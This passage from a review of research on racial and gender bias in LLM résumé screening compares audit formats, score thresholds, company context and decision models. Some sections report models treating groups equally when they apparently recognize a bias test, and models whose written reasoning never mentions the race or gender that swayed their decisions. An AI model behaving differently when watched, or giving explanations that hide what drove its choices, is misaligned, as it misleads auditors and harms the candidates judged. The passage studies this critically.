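| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 2% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 6% | 0% | 99% |
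| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 0% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 2% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 14% | 18% |

The large models almost never preferred the weaker candidate. Most of their errors were abstentions, which were most common when the résumés differed by a single qualification. In the main set of jobs, GPT-5 picked the better candidate in 83% to 90% of these pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, it did so at least 98% of the time.

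Some of the "errors" are debatable. In one pair, the better résumé had an extra sentence about technical curiosity and a passion for new internet technologies, and six of the nine models rated the candidates equal, as a sensible recruiter might. In another, one candidate had a Harvard degree and the other listed no education, but "equivalent practical experience" also met the requirement.

An answer key built this way also can't show who would do well in the job. Lerner had some evidence on that, because interviewing.io had technical interview results for several thousand engineers. GPT-4 rated their coding from 1 to 10 using only their LinkedIn profiles. The AUC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing, although a profile may contain too little information for anyone to do much better.

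A model that abstains often, as Llama 3.3 70B did, can easily abstain on equal candidates. The wording of the prompt can also change how often a model abstains. After Castleman and colleagues rephrased the prompt by hand, Gemma 3 12B abstained on 89% of equal pairs instead of 37%, but its rate of correct choices on unequal pairs fell from 96% to 69%.

When only names signaled identity, the nine models wrongly preferred an equally qualified candidate 10% to 12% of the time for each of the four groups. When an award or organization stated the group, the rate was 14% for White men and 22% to 25% for the other groups. One template was an award from a "National Association of {Demographic Group} Professionals". If the team also used it for White men, the models may have reacted to the unusual organization as well as to the group.

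Castleman and colleagues then removed the option to abstain, and the models chose White men least often. For nurse practitioners, Claude Sonnet 4 had abstained on 97% of equally matched pairs of a man and a woman, choosing the woman in 2% and the man in 1%, so its preferences could affect few candidates. They single it out as a large model whose selection rates were unequal when it couldn't abstain, while GPT-5's were nearly equal.

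Allowing ties did not stop the weaker models from favoring one group. GPT-4o mini abstained on only 38% of evenly matched pairs of Black and White nurse practitioners, choosing the Black candidate in 42% and the White candidate in 21%. The paper also reports that models favored White software engineers when they could abstain. That finding is unreliable because the race figures for that job are identical to the gender figures, almost certainly due to a copying error.

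## The same résumés under different question formats

Most of the audits so far use different résumés, names and models as well as different questions, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of the question. A few studies keep the résumés and models fixed and change only the question. They can test whether scores reveal preferences that yes-or-no answers don't, and whether changing the question can reverse which group a model favors.

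### How a threshold hides a preference

When asked a yes-or-no question about a résumé, the model answers yes if its judgment of the résumé is above a threshold and no otherwise. A name that slightly lowers this judgment changes the answer only for résumés that were just above the threshold. The answers for clearly suitable and clearly unsuitable candidates stay the same, so they don't show the model's preference between names.

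Suppose that a model's judgments follow a bell curve, and that one group's curve lies 0.05 standard deviations below the other's. The gap in yes rates is then approximately

gap ≈ 0.05 × φ(*t*)

where *t* is the threshold, in standard deviations from the average judgment, and φ(*t*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The height is 0.40 in the middle of the curve, 0.18 where 10% of résumés pass and 0.05 where 98% pass.

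| Yes rate | Callback gap (points) | Adverse impact ratio | Résumés needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.96 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.92 | 18,300 |
| 98% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 52,500 |

The preference is the same in every row. The last column gives the number of résumés needed to detect it 80% of the time in an unpaired test. An auditor who could see the underlying judgments would need about 6,300 résumés at any yes rate. Submitting each résumé under both names reduces all these numbers, but an audit near saturation is still by far the least sensitive.

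Callback gaps are therefore hard to compare between models with different yes rates. In the fourteen-model audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 favored White names by 2.1 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B favored Black names by 3.0. But GPT-3.5 said yes to 91% of applicants and Llama to 42%. If both models' judgments followed a bell curve, the same shift in judgment would change fewer decisions at 91% than at 42%. The gaps would then correspond to shifts of 0.13 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 and 0.08 for Llama, so GPT-3.5 would have had the stronger preference despite its smaller gap.

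Real judgments may not follow a smooth curve. In the Dutch test by Lippens, GPT-3.5 gave two-thirds of applicants a score of exactly 70 or 50. A threshold between two clusters could leave every answer unchanged, while one at the edge of a cluster could change many.

### Scores that move while the answer stays yes

Roy and colleagues tested how sensitive different question formats are by varying the qualifications on résumés, because it is then known which résumé should be preferred. Following the method of Castleman and colleagues, they made 14 variants of the full résumé for each of their 14 Indian jobs, removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. For example, a backend software engineer might lose SQL experience or gain experience with Docker. Including the originals, there were 210 résumés. Fifteen experts compared pairs of résumés, and about 80%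 of their judgments agreed with the intended order.

Four open models judged the résumés in six formats: a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of four. For the first three formats, the table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which the average answer moved in the right direction.

| Model | One required removed: yes or no | 1–5 | 0–100 | Three preferred added: yes or no | 1–5 | 0–100 |
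|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 10 | 11 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

This way of counting favors the 100-point scale. Any change in the average score counts, however small, so random variation alone would move it in the right direction in about 7 of the 14 jobs. A model that always answers yes can't show a change by chance. Nemotron's 9 out of 14 for added qualifications is therefore weak evidence that they affected its scores. The original résumés already met every requirement, so it isn't a fault that added qualifications rarely changed a yes-or-no answer. But a missing requirement should count against a candidate, and for three of the four models the scores reflected this clearly better than the yes-or-no answers did.

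MiniMax's answers for the software engineer illustrate the threshold. Its average score was 72.0 for the original résumé, 59.5 with three required qualifications removed and 81.2 with three preferred ones added. It shortlisted every version in all 20 repetitions of the yes-or-no question. Roy and colleagues looked for the score cutoff that best reproduced each model's yes-or-no answers, and MiniMax's was 53, below all three averages.

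The score cutoff that best matched each model's yes-or-no answers was 56 for Nemotron and 73 for DeepSeek and GPT-oss, so résumés with the same score can get a yes from one model and a no from another. The cutoff reproduced Nemotron's answers with a balanced accuracy of 99% (the average of the accuracy on yeses and on noes), but DeepSeek's with only 78%, where guessing would give 50%. For some models, then, a score cutoff only roughly describes how they answer yes or no.

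A model may also overlook a missing qualification. When Roy and colleagues asked for a checklist, MiniMax detected only 26% of the removed requirements and DeepSeek 87%. Some of MiniMax's unchanged answers may therefore come from failing to detect the removal rather than from a low threshold.

Scores also revealed more about which requirements mattered. With GPT-oss, removing SQL from the engineer's résumé lowered the score by about 20 points, while removing automated testing lowered it by about 4. The effects of the three required qualifications differed significantly in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model when the models gave scores, and in 15 when they answered yes or no.

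The team also compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, with other surnames. It made 80 named versions of each résumé and found no significant association between the type of surname and either scores or shortlisting. A search through individual results turned up some large differences, however:

| Model | Names | Scores | Model's usual cutoff |
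|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | Pooja Nadar, Pooja Duraisamy | 55, 78 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rahul Damor, Rahul Tiwari | 30, 70 | 73 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Sneha Yadav, Sneha Jha | 78, 55 | 56 |

The first name in each row belongs to the protected or "reserved" group. These are extreme cases picked from thousands of scores, and one of them favors that group, so they are weak evidence about caste bias. They do show the effect of a threshold. DeepSeek's 40-point difference is the largest, but both scores fall below its cutoff, so it would normally have rejected both candidates. The 23-point differences would normally have changed the outcome.

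### Can the question reverse the bias?

Several studies have found that the favored group depends on the question format. A threshold can't by itself explain this, because it can shrink or hide a gap between groups but can't reverse which group is favored.

*You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B with 320 first names. One task gave the model a job title and eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, and had it pick a candidate. GPT-3.5 picked White women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26. The other task gave the model one person's biography and had it propose a salary. GPT-3.5 offered White women significantly less than White men in 19 of 28 occupations and more in none. Llama 3 offered them less in 16 and more in 3.

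The pattern was reversed for Black men. GPT-3.5 chose their names more often than any other group's in only one occupation, and Llama 3 did so in two, yet both models offered them higher salaries than White men in 16 occupations. Most of the salary differences were below 2%.

The first task showed only names, while the salary task had one version with biographies and one with names only. When the models see only names, every choice is nearly a tie, and even a slight association can decide it. In the names-only version of the salary task, both models generally made White men the highest offers, so the contrast between choosing White women and paying White men more holds when both tasks show only names. The advantage for Black men appeared in the version with biographies, so it might depend on the biographies rather than on the question.

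In *Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation*, Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues kept the résumés identical and changed the task. When four models scored each résumé separately, the groups differed by less than 1 point out of 100, well within chance. When the models ranked the résumés against one another, White women's names came first in 40% of trials, against an expected 25%, and Black men's names came last in 35%. GPT instead ranked Black men above White women. The poster does not mention shuffling the order of the candidates, and without shuffling, position bias could produce such figures. Rozado (2026) found a similar contrast between scores and rankings for gender.

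The most general version of the claim comes from a study outside hiring. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 appeals for help with rent, medical costs or education, modeled on posts on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of appeals by priority, or divided $10,000 among them. In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions lower than White claimants, or about one place in every 15 rankings.

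Lukk argues that differences in format can explain why earlier audits disagree, even about the same model. But the evidence shows a significant gain turning into a significant loss only for Asian claimants. Black claimants' advantage disappeared in the rankings but did not become a penalty, and Hispanic claimants' loss of 0.044 positions was not quite significant.

Format also can't be the whole explanation, because audits that rated one candidate at a time have reached opposite conclusions about GPT-3.5. Lukk's three tasks all produced graded answers rather than a yes or no.

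### Testing the reversal in hiring

Vohra and Ravikiran, in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026), tested whether the reversal carries over to hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, and three proprietary ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For each domain, they took 12 applications without names and gave each one 40 names in turn, covering four racial groups and two genders. Each model rated every application from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no to whether to shortlist the candidate, approve the credit or escalate the patient. It also ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

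The main test, chosen before data collection, was whether the difference between Black and White applicants in hiring changed direction between ratings and rankings. The direction did not change, and none of the 36 planned comparisons across domains, groups and formats remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

These are the results for Black names compared with White ones in hiring:

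| Question | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking of four, original sample | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to +0.20 |
| Ranking of four, enlarged sample | +0.008 positions | −0.044 to +0.060 |

The rating advantage for Black names is about half the size of Lukk's and would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison. Four of the five models rated Black names higher, and the advantage in lending was almost the same size. A small preference for Black names in ratings therefore remains plausible.

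The yes-or-no result is less precise than it looks, because the study used only 12 résumés. Each racial group received 600 answers (12 résumés, 10 names, five models), so a gap of 0.2 points amounts to a single answer. The result looks precise because the interval rules out a callback gap of about 1.6 points, which is what the shift in the ratings (0.04 standard deviations) would produce if judgments followed a bell curve. The overall yes rate was 56%, and yes-or-no answers detect such shifts best when the rate is near 50%.

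The standard error also suggests that a model almost always gave a résumé the same answer under all 40 names, probably because few of the résumés lay near any model's threshold. It was 0.17 points, but would have been nearly 3 if the 600 answers in each group had been independent draws. In the much larger audit by Gao and colleagues, Qwen3.5 changed its answer with the name in 5.6% of pairs. At that rate, fewer than one résumé in 12 would be sensitive to the name. The result is good evidence that names didn't affect the models' answers on these 12 résumés, but weak evidence about borderline candidates.

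The original ranking sample was too small to rule out a penalty of the size Lukk reported, so after seeing the first estimate, Vohra and Ravikiran had all five models rank 600 new groups of four, which added 3,000 rankings. With the larger sample, they could rule out any difference above 0.052 positions between Black and White names in hiring, a limit below Lukk's 0.067. They could not rule out such a difference in lending or triage.

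However, Lukk's 0.067 penalty was for Asian claimants, and Black claimants had no penalty in those rankings. The enlarged sample rules out an effect of that size for Black names, but an equally large Asian penalty in hiring rankings remains possible. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, while Lukk asked models to put the appeals in order, so part of the original reversal may come from forcing a choice.

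To check that their method could find a bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and tried to recover them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The method detects large disparities, but the two smallest, which are closest in size to the disputed effects, can't be distinguished from zero. When the team gave the same five models Lukk's original appeals, the results were in the same direction as Lukk's in both formats, though again neither was significant. Something about charity appeals may cause the reversal, but the experiment is too imprecise to establish this.

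The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender in any domain was 0.049. The difference between the two was not significant, so the data support the paper's claim that format effects "rival" demographic bias, but they don't show that format effects are larger.

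The study also shows why it is important to keep résumés fixed. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, one version seemed to create a penalty of 0.32 points for Black names. However, the schedule had accidentally assigned weaker applications to Black names, with an average baseline rating of 2.96 against 3.39 for White names. When the team compared equivalent applications, the effect of the rewording was −0.01.

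### When a model recognizes the audit

Lukk suspected that models treat groups equally when they recognize a test of bias. Transparent sets of appeals repeated the same appeal under several names. Disguised sets gave each name a different story, and the combinations were balanced over many sets. When asked to divide money among transparent appeals that differed only in race, the typical model split it equally every time. With disguised appeals, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

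Part of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random differences raise the average instead of canceling out. An equal split allows no random differences, but disguised appeals vary in many ways besides the name.

Vohra and Ravikiran included a control to help interpret the equal treatment. In some groups of four, the applications were identical except for the name. In others, they differed only in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby, and the names all suggested the same race and gender. The models declared a tie in every group of either kind. The ties therefore don't show that a model was concealing a racial preference, because otherwise identical applications deserve a tie whether they differ in a name or a hobby.

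In a separate session, the team showed each model its own earlier request and asked about its purpose. How the team asked made a large difference to the answers.

| Request | Chose "fairness test" from a list | Described a fairness test in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, different races | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobbies | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, different races | 70% | 2% |
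| Different applications, no contrast by race or gender | 74% | 5% |

The list evidently suggested the answer, since models chose "fairness test" for 74% of requests that contained no such test. The descriptions models gave in their own words are probably a better guide, though they don't show what affected a decision. For requests about a single application, none of these descriptions mentioned a fairness test. That is mildly reassuring for yes-or-no audits, which normally show one résumé at a time, so a model that sees Lakisha's résumé has no identical copy under Emily's name to compare it with.

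### From an average gap to the person selected

Audits usually report the difference between two groups' yes rates or average scores. If an employer interviews everyone who gets a yes, the difference in yes rates equals the difference in interview rates. But many employers have a fixed number of places and use the model to rank candidates. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether average gaps predict who gets those places.

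In one study, researchers asked ten open models whether a résumé suited one of four jobs and measured the probability of "yes" rather than using the printed answer. They then simulated 1,800 rounds of hiring, each with eight candidates, one from each combination of four racial groups and two genders. The candidates with the highest probabilities were selected. The groups' average gap in probability correlated only weakly (0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement) with their gap in selection rates.

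An alternative measure, the rank-biserial correlation, tracked the selection gap much better, with a correlation of 0.86. It pairs every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other, then subtracts the share of pairs that the second group wins from the share that the first group wins.

The measures can give different results. In an invented example, a model gives each of ten résumés a 98% probability of yes under White names. Under Black names, it gives nine of them 99% and the tenth 70%.

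| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Printed answers | Yes to everyone, no gap |
| Average probability | 98.0% for White names, 96.1% for Black names |
| Choice between the two versions of each résumé | Black name wins nine times out of ten |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in favor of Black names |

One outlier pulls the average down, even though the Black-named candidate would nearly always get the place. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that this kind of skew caused the poor result, as the models' probabilities for résumés bunched near the top with a few extremely low values. When the models graded essays from 1 to 5 in a second task, the scores were more evenly spread, and the correlation between the average gap and the selection gap was 0.89.

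The alternative measure's success is not very surprising, because it counts who outranks whom and the simulated employer selected by rank. The models were also fairly small and old. Still, when Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models from fairest to least fair, the average gap often placed more biased models ahead of less biased ones. An employer who used it to choose a screening model could therefore pick a more biased one.

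### Decision models

A decision model is a recent kind of system that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Auditors can use these probabilities directly to detect shifts too small to change the answer, whereas Tamkin and colleagues had to extract probabilities from Claude 2.0. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, posted November 2026) compared two decision models, JEV and Laya, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol.

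All four systems judged 572 real CVs from 11 occupations on the same seven questions, such as how many of the required skills a CV showed. A formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The GPT models had to choose one level for each question, so one step on the five-level skills scale normally changed the score by 7.5 points. The decision models assigned a probability to each level, so their scores could change by a fraction of a point.

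The team ran the unchanged CVs seven times to measure how much the answers varied from run to run. It then added one line to each CV that stated a gender, ethnicity or region of origin, or gave a name that suggested one.

| System | Typical variation in a CV's score between runs | Top-five places that changed between runs | Largest average score gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.5 points | 2.9% | 0.37 points |
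| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 18.3% | 0.30 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 29.6% | 0.33 points |

The largest gaps were about the same size in JEV and the GPT models, but many were statistically significant in JEV and none were in the GPT models. Compared with White names, JEV scored Black names 0.24 points higher and Asian names 0.11 points lower. The GPT models might have equally strong preferences hidden by their random variation. An auditor who ran GPT-6 Luna only once would see that adding a name changed more than a third of the top five, but not that rerunning the same CVs changes nearly as many.

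Laya gave identical answers in every run, but it could barely distinguish suitable candidates from unsuitable ones (its AUC was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5). Adding one line about identity displaced between 12% and 24% of its top five candidates, even when the line named the reference group. JEV and the GPT models were better at identifying suitable candidates but still mediocre, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.65.

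Ul Haq and colleagues also converted the scores from the seven runs into a yes or no at every cutoff from 5 to 95. The answers changed most often where many scores lay close to the cutoff. For GPT-6 Luna, up to 6% of the answers differed from the most common answer for the same CV. At cutoffs below 22 or above 73, where few CVs had scores nearby, at most 1% of answers from JEV and GPT-6.1 Sol changed. Random variation between runs, like a change of name, affected only the candidates near the cutoff.

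## Hiring context, stated reasons and edits inside the model

An employer who screens résumés with a language model will usually tell it about the company and how many people can be interviewed. Most audits reduce this context to a job title or leave it out. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this context matters by adding details of real employers to a yes-or-no audit. In three leading models of 2025, racial gaps grew from about 1 percentage point to between 6 and 9 points, in favor of Black candidates.

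### Adding a company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks reused the 120 IT résumés from the 2023 test by Veldanda and colleagues, dropping the nine longest from most runs to save memory. Each résumé appeared under Black and White names and under men's and women's names. The model acted as a screening agent and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should be interviewed. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

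- a short reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal
- a warning, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, of legal consequences for discriminating in either direction
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and for requirements that the job doesn't really need
- a long statement of fairness principles, which warned that even a well-meaning model may favor one group

The plain prompt named no company. A second version specified a mid-level IT role at Meta, gave three locations, and added several pages of text about the company's culture from its careers site. A third also asked the model for one or two sentences of reasoning before its answer. The fourth added that more than 200 people had applied, that only ten could be interviewed, and that the model should accept only candidates in roughly the top 10% of the profession.

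The table averages the results over the four instructions. Positive gaps, in percentage points, favor Black candidates or women.

| Model | Measure | Plain prompt | Meta text | Meta text, reasoning first | Reasoning and top-10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Race gap | 1.1 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| | Gender gap | 1.1 | 4.9 | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| | Yes rate | 84% | 68% | 84% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Race gap | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
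| | Gender gap | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| | Yes rate | 80% | 49% | 87% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | Race gap | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| | Gender gap | 3.8 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| | Yes rate | 75% | 59% | 80% | 20% |

In the Claude rows, the first two columns are for Claude Sonnet 4. The last two are for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% rule.

Four open models showed the same tendency. In the plain setting, all four had average race gaps below 2 points. With the Meta text, the gap was 11.6 points for Mistral Small 24B, 10.3 for Gemma-3 12B, 3.8 for Gemma-3 27B and 2.1 for Gemma-2 27B.

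Each group's rate on a single prompt comes from 222 or 240 versions of the résumés. If the two résumés in a pair got different decisions one time in ten, a gap on one prompt would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Averaging over four prompts narrows this margin, but Karvonen and Marks calculate their error bars as if the four runs were independent. All four use the same résumés, so the true margins could be up to twice as wide as reported. The large gaps would still exceed margins that wide, but gaps of 2 or 3 points are uncertain.

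The threshold mechanism could explain part of the growth in the gaps, since the Meta text also made the models stricter and a given preference changes more decisions when the yes rate is near 50%. But it explains little of the growth for race. If Claude's judgments followed a bell curve, the fall in its yes rate from 84% to 68% would have raised its racial gap from 1.1 points to about 1.7, compared with the 8.9 observed. The mechanism explains more of the growth in GPT-4o's gender gap, which it alone would have raised from 3.8 points to about 4.7, compared with the 6.1 observed.

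### Reasoning first, and the top 10%

Karvonen and Marks report that asking for reasoning eliminated the racial gap and that the selectivity rule brought it back. The figures fit that account well only for Gemini. GPT-4o kept a race gap of 3.8 points when it reasoned first, in the same direction under all four instructions. For Claude, the comparison with the direct answers is unreliable because the model changed.

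Reasoning also made the models more lenient, which can hide a preference. GPT-4o's yes rate rose from 59% to 80%. If scores follow a bell curve, that rise alone would have cut its race gap from 6.6 points to about 4.8, so it may account for most of GPT-4o's improvement. For Gemini, leniency would account for about half of the fall in its race gap.

None of the models followed the top-10% rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet advanced 62% of the candidates and GPT-4o 20%. Because GPT-4o advanced so few candidates, its gaps are larger in relative terms. It advanced 24% of the women and 16% of the men, an adverse impact ratio of 0.67. When told to check for hidden assumptions, it advanced 28 of 222 Black versions and 14 of 222 White ones, a ratio of 0.5.

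### Which part of the context matters?

The culture text from Meta contained phrases about diversity, which seemed the likely cause of the gaps. Karvonen and Marks deleted the section on accessibility and engagement, where most of these phrases appeared, and tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash again. The gaps stayed about the same size. The researchers also tried text from Palantir, for a job in Texas, and from General Motors, and the gaps again favored Black candidates and women.

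These checks don't fully rule out an effect from the diversity language. The trimmed Meta text still listed "Serve everyone" among the company's principles. Palantir's text opened with a request for a wide range of backgrounds, and General Motors' included a paragraph headed "Be Inclusive".

The anti-bias instructions may also have contributed to the gap, and the experiment can't rule that out either. Every reported result comes from a prompt that contained one, so the results don't show whether the instructions reduced the gap, enlarged it or had no effect.

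Karvonen and Marks treat the small gaps in the plain setting as confirmation that simple instructions remove bias there. In support, they cite Tamkin and colleagues, who did reduce race and gender gaps with instructions, but also Veldanda and colleagues, who found no significant race or gender gap to reduce.

No instruction was reliably the best. With the Meta text, the legal warning held Mistral's race gap to 4 points, while the other three instructions left it at 13 to 15. But under the top-10% rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was largest with the same warning, at almost 12 points. The long statement said that favoring candidates by race was wrong "regardless of direction", yet with the Meta text GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still favored Black candidates by 8 to 11 points.

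The prompt in the fourteen-model audit by Gao and colleagues also named a real company and a location, but it had no culture text or anti-bias instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both studies tested, favored Black names by 0.4 points in that audit and by 8.4 points with the Meta text, although its yes rates were similar, at 40% and 49%. A company's name and location are therefore probably not enough to produce a large gap. The culture text, the instruction or the two together seem more likely causes, though the résumés also differed.

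None of the audits described here repeats the company-text test on a model released in 2026. The closest is *Minimal But Conditional*, which added language about culture fit to its prompts for three current models and found very small gaps by race and gender.

### The wording of the job advertisement

Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the wording of job advertisements, writing 20 pairs in which both versions had the same job title. One version used inclusive language, such as a promise of structured and bias-aware evaluation. The other used what they call coded-exclusion language, such as "polished professional style", which research on elite hiring has linked to the exclusion of applicants by class and race. Six small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate. The candidate's profile gave only a race and a statement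 that the person was looking for new opportunities.

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Coded-exclusion wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger falls in the other groups' scores as a cultural-fit penalty. But on average, none of those groups scored below White candidates under either wording. They scored higher than White candidates under the inclusive wording, and the exclusionary wording removed most of that advantage. Mistral 7B was the exception, scoring non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones under the exclusionary wording.

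The inclusive result resembles Karvonen and Marks's finding with corporate culture pages, which also tend to use inclusive language. The two studies differ on whether the language is responsible. Inclusive language made a large difference to the small models here, but deleting most of it from Meta's text made little difference to the larger models that Karvonen and Marks tested.

The gender experiment compared job advertisements full of words such as "competitive" and "decisive" with others that stressed cooperation and support. Women scored 6.72 under the competitive wording and 7.53 under the cooperative wording, while men scored 6.85 and 7.11. Only the change for women was significant. Most of the difference between women and men came from the cooperative advertisements, where women scored 0.42 points higher than men, compared with 0.13 points lower under the competitive wording. The job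 titles also changed, from roles like sales strategist to roles like patient care coordinator. When the models saw only the descriptions, the change for women was still 0.69 points, and when they saw only the titles, it was not significant.

To find out how much of the racial pattern came from the stated race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi ran a version in which the model played a job seeker and rated its interest in the job. With no race stated, the exclusionary wording lowered interest by 0.73 points. With a race stated, interest fell by 0.68 points for White personas, 1.08 for Asian, 1.25 for Hispanic and 1.60 for Black ones. The stated race therefore accounts for essentially all of the difference between groups, but for just over half of the total fall for Black personas and less than half for the others, because the wording also lowered interest when no race was stated.

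The group differences came from the label, as one would expect, since nothing else in the profile could have distinguished one group from another. The experiment can't show whether a name on a full résumé would have the same effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi expect that near-empty profiles and explicit labels made the effects larger than they would be with real résumés. They also asked how well a job suited a person, as a job board might, rather than whether an employer should interview that person.

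### What the models gave as reasons

Karvonen and Marks checked whether an employer could catch bias by reading the reasoning a model writes before it decides. They looked at GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in conditions where the outcomes showed a significant gap. Neither a keyword search of the reasoning nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender as a factor.

They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They loosened the selectivity rule to 20 interviews so that the model accepted 39% of candidates. Under this rule, it advanced Black candidates and women 10 to 11 points more often than White candidates and men. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the identity, but the reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of these cases.

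In one of these cases, the résumé belonged to an IT specialist with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. Under the name Tamika Williams, Claude's explanation noted the government background and unpolished format but recommended an interview because of the candidate's leadership and technical skills. Under the name Todd Baker, it listed much the same strengths but rejected the candidate because of the same background and format. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare them to notice the inconsistency.

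Some of the 63 cases probably had nothing to do with identity, since a model that writes long reasoning can reach a different conclusion when it reads the same résumé twice. But chance would not favor the same groups so consistently, so identity must have influenced some of the decisions without appearing in the explanation. The test does not show whether the model was concealing that influence. It could have leaned slightly toward one candidate and then written reasons to match.

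Karvonen and Marks also looked for signs of race and gender in the models' internal activity. While the models reasoned, features related to these traits were easier to find in the later layers, even though the models' text didn't mention them. However, Karvonen and Marks tested few models and warn that their method left room for cherry-picking.

The closest repeat, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), complicates these findings. It used the same résumé collection and an IT job at Meta to test seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Its dataset had 1,336 entries, the same as the number of named résumés in the 2023 study, so it presumably included the teachers and construction workers too. The researchers had a language model read 30 entries and propose traits that might affect a decision, rather than choosing the traits themselves.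 Other models then wrote versions of each résumé with the trait added or removed, and the researchers used McNemar's test to identify the traits that changed the outcome.

With reasoning on, the method found unstated preferences for women in five of the seven models and for Black candidates or names in five. The gaps ranged from about 3 to 5 points, and none favored men or White candidates. The strict tests discard borderline results, so the number of biases found is a lower bound. Arcuschin and colleagues call the sizes lower bounds for the same reason, but the sizes of the biases that pass are more likely to be too high, since some pass only because chance enlarged the measured gap.

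The study also found that some models did mention identity. It counted a bias as unstated only if the reasoning cited the trait in no more than 30% of the pairs whose outcome changed, and in one version of the race test this rule excluded six of the seven models. The program that judged the reasoning tended to see too many citations, so the rule may have excluded too many models. Grok mentioned identity most openly. One race-related trait came up in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's, and it described one applicant as a "likely underrepresented minority based on name".

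If a model's stated reasons don't mention race or gender, an employer can't take that as evidence that they played no part in the decision. A mention doesn't prove that they influenced it either, because in a separate task on loans, Grok often noted an applicant's background and then dismissed it as irrelevant.

### A college in place of a name

Employers sometimes remove names from résumés before screening them. To test whether this would be enough to prevent bias, Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate was an active member of a college's "Alumni Tech Network". The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are not Black. They matched the colleges roughly by academic standing and city.

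With the Meta text in the prompt, the four open models favored the candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse. The average gap was 7.6 points for both Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B, 2.6 for Gemma-3 27B and 2.3 for Gemma-2 27B. The gap was about three-quarters as large as the gap measured with names for Gemma-3 12B, and about two-thirds as large for Mistral Small.

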